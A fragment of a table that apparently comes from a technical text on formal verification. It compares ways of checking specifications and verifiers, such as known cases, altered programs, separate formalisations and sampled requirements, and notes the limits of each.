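| Known cases | Yes, for the cases tried | Only with cases from real use | Sometimes, if the verifier decides a known case wrongly |
| Altered programs | Finds missing requirements, but not a strong specification of the wrong thing | No | Sometimes, if an accepted program breaks the specification when it runs |
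| Separate formalisations | Yes, unless both contain the same mistake | Only if the authors also describe the environment separately | No, if both use the same verifier |
| Human judgement of certified cases | Yes, where people can tell right from wrong | Only with cases from real use | Yes, if the system's output contradicts the certificate |
| Sampled requirements | Yes, if the population includes the missing requirement | Only with examples from real use | Sometimes, if a sampled requirement repeats the certified property |
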